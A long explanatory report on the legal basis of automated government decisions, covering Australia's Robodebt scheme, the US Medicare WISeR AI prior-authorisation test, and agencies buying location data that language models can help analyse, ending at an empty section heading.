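Human Services defended the method by saying that recipients had a chance to provide better figures and that, if they did not, the average was the best evidence available. This is reasonable when only the recipient knows what they earned. But Human Services could require employers to provide information, and it largely stopped using that power under Robodebt. Even if no better evidence exists, an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight.

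### The powers officials relied on

Parliament passed no law specifically for Robodebt. Officials relied on existing powers to match data with the tax office and to recover overpayments, including by reducing current benefits or taking tax refunds. They also had section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the Secretary, the official in charge of the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. Other federal laws, including the *National Health Act 1953*, have similar provisions.

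Section 6A deals with the objection that no official made the decision, though it is harder to say whether software can make a legal "decision" at all. The section does not give the program any power that the Secretary lacks, so if the Secretary could not lawfully find a debt from an annual average, neither could the program. The recovery powers did not remove this limit, because they applied only if a debt existed.

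The data matching had a firmer legal basis because agencies had done it for decades, but the inquiry still saw a serious question about whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully. Tax officials could share data to administer social security law, but Human Services had not made clear to them how it would use the data. German police had a similar problem when they reused witnesses' details without checking why officers had collected them.

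Officials had a practical reason to automate the work. In 2014 Human Services found income discrepancies for about 260,000 people in the latest financial year but had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases. Using software only to choose which cases to investigate would have been much easier to defend under the existing law. The average would have been a lead, as the FBI says its face matches are, and an officer would still have had to establish the debt.

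Human Services staff thought the law allowed them to go further. In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, wrote that the legislation was "not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, but he noted that departmental policy permitted it only as a last resort. In a draft of the proposal that December, the answer to whether it required legislation was "no". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had asked the department's lawyers about that answer.

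### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet submission

The Department of Social Services, a separate body, was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. On 7 November 2014 one of its policy officials, David Mason, advised colleagues that the method "does not accord with legislation". He could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. A department lawyer wrote more cautiously on 18 December that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at Social Services told Human Services about these conclusions before Christmas.

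Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. The department's ideas included averaging, with estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion. In its draft of 15 January 2015, the department acknowledged that the proposal would need a change of policy and might need a change in the law. On 20 January, Social Services replied that neither current policy nor legislation supported it.

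The next day Ryman drafted a response arguing that no legislation stated how to calculate a debt. He asked two colleagues to check it: "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she didn't think so. His argument was flawed because the law did state how to calculate the benefit, and an overpayment is the difference between that amount and what the person received.

On the afternoon of 22 January, Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, that an average could not prove an overpayment without more information about the particular fortnight. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this but said his department lacked the staff to collect the information. Later that afternoon, a colleague asked Ryman to approve a request for legal advice on averaging. He told her to hold off, writing, "I think we are very safe". Withnell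 then sent his superior a revised attachment to the minister's brief. He had removed every reference to income smoothing and to the need for legislation, but kept the mention of a possible change of policy.

New legislation would have had to apply retrospectively, because the first debts would relate to benefits paid between 2010 and 2013. Whitecross thought this could not be done and called the problem "pretty fatal" to the proposal. The department's lawyers, consulted briefly, also warned of possible constitutional problems. Admitting that the scheme needed a new law could therefore have cost the government much of the expected saving, which may partly explain why the wording of the brief mattered so much.

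Morrison authorised further work on 20 February. The inquiry found that the document he approved had acknowledged the need for legislative change. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the scheme as part of the budget. The submission to the committee did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the submission. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or by Kathryn Campbell, then head of Human Services, although the inquiry had made adverse findings about both.

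### Why review took so long

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts. That year Parliament strengthened the government's debt-recovery powers, including by removing a six-year time limit on legal proceedings, but it did not address averaging.

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many succeeded. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, refers to numerous decisions against averaging at the tribunal's first level. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made five such decisions in 2017. Human Services did not appeal his rulings, so they never led to a court judgment that would have applied to everyone. The next person with an averaged debt had to start again, often without knowing that others had won, because the tribunal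 did not publish first-level social security decisions.

Human Services could legitimately accept a loss in any one case without appealing, but in many other cases it kept using the method that the tribunal had rejected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing significant first-level decisions and setting up a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention.

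The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped the scheme early. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services could have disclosed its earlier doubts. According to the inquiry, its officials did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting in January. They later provided it along with new advice, and explained that Human Services had changed the proposal in response to their concerns. The inquiry called this explanation "plainly false". In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it continued for more than two years.

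The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence. Some key admissions had come from its own hearings, and prosecutors cannot legally use them in a criminal trial.

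Doubts inside Human Services did not lead to a prompt answer either. Mark Gladman, one of its senior lawyers, told the inquiry that he had raised concerns in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported that Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". She recommended requiring officials to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

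### Amato, the class action and the refunds

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

Later that month the Federal Court made orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards an averaged debt. The orders declared the demand invalid because the information available to the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the money. An official who had done the same calculation by hand would also have lacked the evidence. The government consented to the orders, so the court did not have to decide how far section 6A lets a department automate its decisions.

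The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. It also refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia. After the inquiry revealed more about what officials had known, the class action's lawyers challenged the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a year later that planned legislation would exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

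The inquiry concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed it money.

### Reform of the law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people subject to automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process worked, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

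The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The inquiry's list also includes a 57th, unnumbered recommendation to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents, which would make it easier for outsiders to see a submission like the one from March 2015.

The government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The inquiry recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the point. These budget rules respond to what happened in 2015, and may do more to prevent another Robodebt than a law about software, because ministers would see any legal doubts before approving a scheme.

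The general framework for automated decisions has moved much more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. The government was still consulting in September.

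Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when they have used automation, let staff override a computer's decision and strengthen oversight. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

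Parliament has enacted one general change, a 2024 transparency rule in privacy law. Organisations subject to it, including federal agencies, must comply from 10 December 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that they will have to include key details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Such a notice might have helped people on benefits understand where their debts came from, but it would not have required Human Services to show that the calculation was lawful.

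Official drafting guidance has also become stricter. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Senate committees also check whether a bill would let software make decisions that require judgement, or apply fixed criteria where each case should be considered on its merits. This guidance would prevent agencies from relying on silence in an old statute. But section 6A already expressly authorised Human Services to use computer programs, so a similar clause in a new law would not prevent the same mistake unless officials also checked the rule the program applied.

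Parliament is also legislating on automation in particular services. Since November 2025 the government has used a computerised tool to classify older people's care needs. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews, July 2026) reported that the responsible department had received 834 requests for internal review. By then the Senate had passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it, but the lower house had not yet approved it. In August, Parliament passed changes to the national disability insurance scheme that allow more automation. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that dozens of politicians were absent for the vote.

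## United States: AI review of Medicare treatment requests under a power to test payment models

A 2010 law lets the officials who run Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, experiment with how it pays for care. This power is much broader than the one behind the street face scans. Since January 2026, officials have used it to have technology companies decide, with the help of AI, whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. The law seems to allow a limited test of requiring approval before treatment, and probably the use of AI in that test. Whether it allows paying the companies out of the savings is more open to dispute, and the law would not support a permanent national scheme without further steps.

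### From request to decision

Prior authorisation means that, before treating a patient, a doctor asks the insurer to confirm that it will cover the treatment. Private insurers use it widely. Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, had required it for only a short list of services, including some hospital outpatient procedures and repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. For most other care, doctors treated the patient and then sent a claim to a regional contractor. Fewer than 1 percent of claims were reviewed manually, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), citing a 2016 report.

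The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned one company to each state.

Suppose a woman in Ohio has severe back pain and her doctor recommends a steroid injection near the spine. The doctor's office sends her records to Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, or to the regional contractor, which forwards them to Innovaccer. Innovaccer uses its software to help check the records against Medicare's published coverage rules. Since 5 January 2026, the companies have had 72 hours to answer requests sent through their portals, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

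If Innovaccer approves the request, the doctor receives a tracking number to put on the claim, and Medicare pays as long as the claim is in order. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision against payment, so the software alone should not refuse a request. After a refusal, the doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as she likes, and can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician.

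The doctor may give the injection without requesting approval first. Innovaccer then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and if it finds the injection unnecessary, the Medicare contractor denies the claim. CMS calls the advance request voluntary, but Innovaccer reviews the injection whether or not the doctor makes one. The companies do more than supply a tool, because CMS's contractors must act on their decisions.

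Patients and doctors keep their existing right of appeal, but the appeal process starts only when the contractor denies a claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment (CMS, 2025). If the doctor in Ohio will not risk giving the injection without being paid, her patient cannot appeal.

### What section 1115A allows

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added section 1115A to the Social Security Act. The section created an Innovation Center within CMS to test "innovative payment and service delivery models" that reduce spending while preserving or improving care. Its text, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, lets the health secretary select a model if evidence shows that it addresses a defined population with poor outcomes or "potentially avoidable expenditures". The secretary may limit a test to certain areas and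 waive Medicare rules where the test requires it.

Much of WISeR fits these words well. It runs for six years in six states, which CMS chose partly so it could compare them with similar states outside the model, and it covers services that CMS has some reason to think doctors overuse. The section does not mention AI, but the factors it lists for the Center to consider include a model's use of technology, such as electronic records and remote monitoring.

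CMS had already used this power to test prior authorisation for ambulance trips, and Congress passed a law in 2015 that dealt with that test. Legislators therefore knew that a model could involve prior authorisation, and they left the power in place.

The companies' role fits the section less easily. The section gives 27 examples of models, most of which change how Medicare pays the people who treat patients or how those people organise care. WISeR leaves payments to doctors unchanged but pays the reviewers in a new way. CMS describes it as the first Innovation Center model whose only participants are technology companies. A critic could reasonably argue that WISeR is a way of processing claims, not a model for paying for or delivering care.

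CMS can reply that the list of examples is expressly open-ended, and that paying a company from the spending it helps Medicare avoid is an innovative payment. That is probably the better reading for a temporary test. But it leaves the section with few limits, since almost any change to how Medicare handles its bills could count as a payment model.

Officials seem to have anticipated an objection to using outside companies. They waived parts of two provisions that limit prior authorisation for medical equipment and physicians' services. They also waived any wording in them that someone might read as restricting who may carry out the reviews.

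The companies are supposed to apply the same coverage rules that Medicare's contractors applied before, so a company that wrongly refuses an injection has misapplied a lawful rule. That gives WISeR a stronger legal basis than Robodebt, which relied on income averages that could not establish the debts the Australian government demanded.

The section sets much stricter conditions for expanding a model after a test. The secretary must issue a formal rule and find that the expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits. The agency's chief actuary must certify that the expansion would not increase net spending. During a test, the secretary must change or end it unless it is expected to save money without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending.

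CMS could also enlarge the test itself, so the line between testing and expanding matters. CMS has said it may add services, companies and regions in later years. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published CMS records, including a planning document from June 2025. According to EFF, the document shows that CMS considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. The present model excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. Adding urgent treatment in more states while still calling it a test would be a much more doubtful use of the power.

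A court may never decide where the line is. Section 1115A bars judicial review of which models and participants the agency selects, and of a model's "elements, parameters, scope, and duration". Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves, but a challenger would first need to persuade them that WISeR falls so far outside the section that the bar does not apply. A patient's appeal would not settle the question either, because it concerns whether her treatment met the coverage rules. EFF's lawsuit, filed in March 2026, has revealed more about the model than any other, but it seeks records and does not challenge the agency's authority.

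### Waste and the reason to refuse

CMS has good reasons to check more claims. Its notice cites estimates that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, and Medicare spent $1 trillion in 2023. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by doing unnecessary procedures, which can injure patients. The notice also cites a 2019 study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

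The ambulance test is the agency's best evidence that advance approval can be safe. A 2021 evaluation of the test found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS also says its earlier prior authorisation schemes contributed to large reductions in spending on the services they covered. However, the regional contractors ran those reviews, and Medicare pays their reviewing costs whatever they decide.

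WISeR pays companies a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. EFF puts that share at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At 20 percent, a company would earn $2,000 for refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, told CMS in July 2025 that this payment method created a clear risk that companies would refuse necessary care to produce savings.

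CMS pays companies less if they score badly on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. According to the records EFF obtained, a low score costs them only 5 to 10 percent, which would still leave at least $1,800 in this example. Companies also lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which is a stronger deterrent but has no effect when the doctor gives up on the treatment.

Requiring a clinician to approve each refusal is a safeguard, but the clinician reviews cases for a company that gains from refusals. EFF also points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. Little is known about how the companies' software works or what data they used to train it.

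Medicare already paid reviewers out of savings before WISeR. Its "recovery auditors" earn a share of the overpayments they identify, according to GAO. But they review claims after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid, so a mistake may cost a hospital money. A mistake by a WISeR company can leave a patient in pain because the company reviews the request before treatment.

CMS also had a simpler way to save money on at least one service, without reviewing patients' records. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced a flat price for skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that will not heal. Think Global Health reports that the change should cut spending on these products by 90 percent and save nearly $20 billion a year. If it does, the companies will have much less waste left to find.

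### The first months

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. Its portal was still not working by a postponed deadline of 5 February 2026, and CMS threatened to withhold payments. In survey responses from March, Ohio providers described patients in pain who waited weeks for an answer.

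According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS also wrote to three of the other companies in February and March. On 6 February it told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it on 27 February. Both companies later said they had largely fixed these problems. On 17 March CMS asked Virtix, in Washington state, about blank or incomplete letters and a questionable pattern of denials.

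Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These numbers are high, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so it would expect more denials than for ordinary care, and some requests may have lacked the right documents. The share of denials overturned on appeal would help show how many were wrong, but EFF's account of the records does not include it.

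The Texas figures have a similar problem. AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, cites a March 2026 Washington Post analysis that found the company there initially approved 62 percent of requests, and that the rate rose to 84 percent after human review. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, was 92 percent. That rate covers a different mix of services, so comparing the two stages in Texas is more useful. If both percentages refer to the same requests, people approved about 58 percent of those that had not passed at first. Human review clearly made a difference, and many patients with valid requests had to wait for it.

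Reports differ on how long patients wait, possibly because they measure different periods. In an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to win approval. In a June letter to CMS, lawmakers quoted reported turnaround times of one to three days, but objected that these seemed to cover only the time until the company decided, and not the further wait for a tracking number (Rep. Suzan DelBene's office, 2026). Both accounts could therefore be accurate, although the survey was small and hospitals have an interest in fewer checks.

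Many of the delays had little to do with AI. In Arizona, a billing mismatch led Medicare to refuse payment for care that Zyter had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. CMS made Virtix submit a corrective action plan, but Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that the agency's findings concerned missed deadlines, not the software's accuracy. In April 2026, CMS postponed review of two of the services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare.

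### GAO and Congress

In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent the model to Congress before starting it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses before they take effect. The health department replied that its notice was only guidance, and that its models were voluntary and did not change the coverage rules.

GAO rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026. It found that doctors offering the selected services in the six states could not avoid review by a company, and that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. CMS should therefore have submitted the notice under the Congressional Review Act. GAO did not rule on whether section 1115A authorises WISeR. The section's waiver power covers only certain health and welfare provisions, so it did not excuse CMS from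 submitting the notice. Congress exempted these tests from the Paperwork Reduction Act but not from the Congressional Review Act.

GAO cannot stop a programme, but its decision let opponents in Congress use a special procedure for repealing rules. Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR AI prior auth* reported that Democrats introduced resolutions in both houses in May. On 16 July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up its version.

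Section 1115A gives the Innovation Center $10 billion for each ten-year period, so Congress cannot end WISeR just by failing to renew its budget. Opponents need a law that expressly forbids the spending. The Society of Interventional Radiology's *Health Policy Affairs* reported that during the October 2025 government shutdown, the Center's director, Abe Sutton, said the launch would go ahead because Congress had already appropriated the money.

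Opponents of WISeR came closer to blocking it than the Senate vote suggests. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill barring federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the model running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

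## United States: buying personal data instead of obtaining a warrant

US agencies that want to know where a phone has been can ask a judge for a warrant or, in many cases, buy the record from a company, which they treat as ordinary procurement. Their position, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, is that the Supreme Court's warrant requirement applies when the government compels a company to hand over records, but not when the company sells them. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that courts have not squarely decided whether that is right. Language models have made the purchased data much more revealing.

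### Two routes to one location record

Suppose a nurse in Denver uses a weather app that records her phone's location to show the local forecast. One evening she walks past a shop shortly before a robbery, and the police want to know whose phones were nearby.

If the police demand the record from the app's maker, they now generally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a magistrate probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the data contains evidence of the crime, and the warrant must describe what they may search. The company can also object. In *Chatrie*, the Virginia robbery case, officers first asked Google for further data on all 19 phones it had found in the area. They shortened the list only because Google insisted, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's U.S. Supreme Court concurrence. If prosecutors charge the nurse, she can ask the court to exclude the data, although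 courts often admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant.

The police could instead buy the data. The app's maker may sell the nurse's location to a broker, which combines it with data from other apps and sells access to the result. The police can pay for that access without showing probable cause, and no judge limits the search to one street or one evening. The broker has little reason to object, since it profits from the sale. If officers use the data only as a lead, the nurse may never learn that they had it.

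Purchased records often contain an advertising identifier, a code that advertisers use to recognise a phone, instead of a name or phone number. ICE argues that this removes any Fourth Amendment concern. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) call the argument spurious because buyers can work out whose phone it is. That would be easy in the nurse's case, because a phone that is at her address overnight and at her hospital during her working hours is almost certainly hers.

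Google can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*, because in July 2025 it moved these location records onto users' devices. Many other companies still hold such data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows its apps to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them.

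### What agencies have bought

The IRS, Border Patrol, ICE, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI have all bought location data without a warrant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), which cites documentation from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. One leading broker that sells to government collected more than 17 billion location signals a day from roughly a billion phones. The Federal Trade Commission found that the data was not anonymous and could easily be used to identify people.

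Some buyers were not law enforcement agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for data from tens of millions of phones, partly to monitor compliance with curfews. A California county used location data to count attendance at a church's services. The data was precise enough to show who had entered which building on the church's property, which is more than a count requires.

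The Defense Department acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history.

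Government lawyers do not all agree that buying personal data without a warrant is lawful. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that some government bodies had concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates such purchases, although most treated buying data as a valid way around the amendment.

After Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress prohibited domestic bulk collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2015. Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that buying data undermines this prohibition. The 2015 law restricted one particular power, so agencies can buy data without breaking it. The location and browsing records they can buy reveal considerably more than the phone records did.

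### From bank slips to phone locations

The third-party doctrine comes from two cases about ordinary business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. The Court applied the same reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the numbers a man had dialled from his landline.

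In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the mobile phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and because people do not really choose to share them, since they can hardly manage without a phone and the phone creates the records automatically. The Court left open whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

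In *Chatrie* the government argued that police did not need a warrant for two hours of location data, because so short a record reveals little about a person's life. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers who look at only two hours still select them from a record of all the user's movements. Google's data was also far more precise and frequent than the records in *Carpenter*. Google located a phone to within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, while the phone companies had recorded Carpenter's location about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

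The government also argued that users had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Kagan answered that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that Google had repeatedly prompted users without explaining how much it would record.

The vote was 6–3, but only five justices, including Kagan, supported this reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but would have reached that result by treating the location history as Chatrie's property.

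In both cases the police had compelled a company to produce the records, so neither ruling dealt with purchases. The wording of the *Chatrie* opinion can support either side. Under one passage, police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which suggests that compulsion matters. Under another, they conduct a search when they "acquire" the records, which would naturally include buying them.

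The Court also left open how far its reasoning extends beyond location. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the majority compared location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars stored online, so the police may need a warrant for those too. Bank records are different because *Miller* still applies. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that the police could not tell whether they now needed a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Agencies also buy browsing and financial data, so even a ruling against buying location data might leave much of the market unaffected.

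### Whether a warrant should be necessary for bought data

The police learn the same thing about the nurse in Denver whether they demand the record or pay for it, so Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should not determine whether they need a warrant. The majority in *Chatrie* held that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information in a way that lets companies freely pass it on to the government. Few people who open a torch or prayer app expect it to sell records of their movements. Users of these apps arguably share their location even less willingly than Google's users, who could at least view and edit their own history.

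The government's best reply is that the Constitution restricts what the government does, and a company that sells its records to an agency is treating the agency like its other customers. Much of the reasoning for this is in Alito's dissent, although he did not discuss purchases. He thinks people who let a company use their data for its own business accept the risk that it will disclose the data to others, including the police. He also cites older decisions that allowed police to search rubbish left at the kerb and observe property from the air without a warrant. In those cases, the police used access that other people also had, and a broker's data is likewise available to other buyers.

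That comparison has limits, because some brokers package their data for government and an ordinary person could not easily buy the movements of a billion phones. The Court has also rejected a similar argument about travel in public. In *Carpenter*, it accepted that drivers do not expect the police to record every journey they make, even though anyone may see their cars on the road.

A practical defence of purchases is that a strict warrant rule could stop some useful work. A warrant normally requires evidence of a crime, and an agency looking for foreign spies or studying an epidemic may have none. *Chatrie* does not rule out an exception, because the majority linked the warrant requirement to searches for evidence of a crime. A court could decide that buying data for another purpose is a search that needs no warrant if it is reasonable.

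Gorsuch's property approach could favour either side. He relied partly on Google's agreement with Chatrie, in which the company described the data as the user's own and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. If the weather app's terms allow its maker to sell location data, the nurse has a weaker claim to own it.

For criminal investigations, the argument for requiring a warrant seems stronger. The majority opinions in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* relied on how much location data reveals and how little choice people have about creating it, and both points still apply when an agency buys the data from a broker. But the courts may take years to decide whether agencies need a warrant to buy it. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so the people affected rarely know enough to sue, and *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court seven years after the warrant in that case.

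### What language models add

Agencies could combine purchased data before language models existed, using programs such as Palantir's Gotham to build a "pattern of life", a picture of someone's routines and contacts. To link two datasets, such programs typically need a detail that appears in both, such as a name or phone number. ICE has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link government and commercial records.

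Language models can link records that have no such detail in common by comparing what people write about and how they write it. They can also read reports, transcripts and social media posts that no analyst has sorted into categories. If the nurse writes anonymously about her night shifts, her two greyhounds and a half-marathon in Boulder, a model could look for a professional profile that fits. An agency with her phone's location data could then check whether the phone was in Boulder on race day.

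In recent studies cited by Just Security, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a published set of interviews after the publisher had removed identifying details. Removing names therefore does not reliably protect people. But identifying some participants is much easier than identifying most people in a large dataset, and a model that names the right person in one case may name the wrong person in another.

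Models can also infer political views from text that does not state them. An analyst can therefore start with a characteristic and search for everyone who seems to have it. Just Security gives the examples of searching for people likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally. Such searches could help intelligence work, for instance by finding people whom a foreign government is trying to recruit, but they examine everyone in the dataset.

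Even an accurate model would make many mistakes in a search like this. If a dataset covered a million people, 1,000 of whom were organising protests, a model that correctly classified 95 percent of organisers and 95 percent of everyone else would find 950 organisers and wrongly flag 49,950 other people. Fewer than one in 50 of the people it flagged would be organisers. The correct results would be a problem too, because organising a protest is lawful.

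An analyst who checks the results could remove some errors, but would need to know how far to trust the model. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. If those are percentage points, an answer a model rated 90 percent certain would have a 30 to 70 percent chance of being right. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better. Analysts would still have a reason to act on doubtful results, because they are more likely to be blamed for missing a threat than for investigating a harmless person.

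During its dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon asked the company to allow this kind of analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, according to a New York Times story that Scott quotes.

*Chatrie* offers little guidance on this step because it concerned how police acquired data, not what they did with it afterwards. A German court could object to the analysis itself, but in the United States much depends on the rules the executive branch has written for itself.

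### Executive Order 12333 and the 2024 framework

Intelligence agencies work mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, and the procedures that implement it. These rules allow the Defense Department to collect information about foreign governments, organisations and people for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Requiring a foreign purpose does limit collection, but officials can interpret that purpose broadly. Just Security points out that the Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorists, which could give agencies a reason to investigate Americans only remotely linked to those affiliates.

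Under the intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for commercially available information, "sensitive" data is supposed to receive stronger protection, but each agency decides which data qualifies. The agency considers whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans and whether more than a minimal amount of the data shows Americans' pattern of life over an extended period. The framework does not expressly list location data as sensitive.

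Agencies also choose which safeguards to apply. They can restrict access, require written reasons and approval, or delete information about Americans. Some discretion makes sense, because data on foreign shipping movements does not need the same protection as data from American phones. But the framework could have listed a few kinds of data as always sensitive and let agencies judge the rest.

The reference to an extended period already looks outdated. It resembles the seven days in *Carpenter*, but in *Chatrie* the Court rejected the idea that a short period of location data deserves no protection. The framework also does not address the possibility that an agency may delete names and still be able to use a language model to identify people from the remaining data. It does not apply to local police who buy the same data.

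President Joe Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security in 2024, with a framework that also covered purchased data. The Trump administration rescinded both on 5 June 2026. Its replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, but does not explain how. A more detailed policy was due in September.

### The bills and the Section 702 renewal

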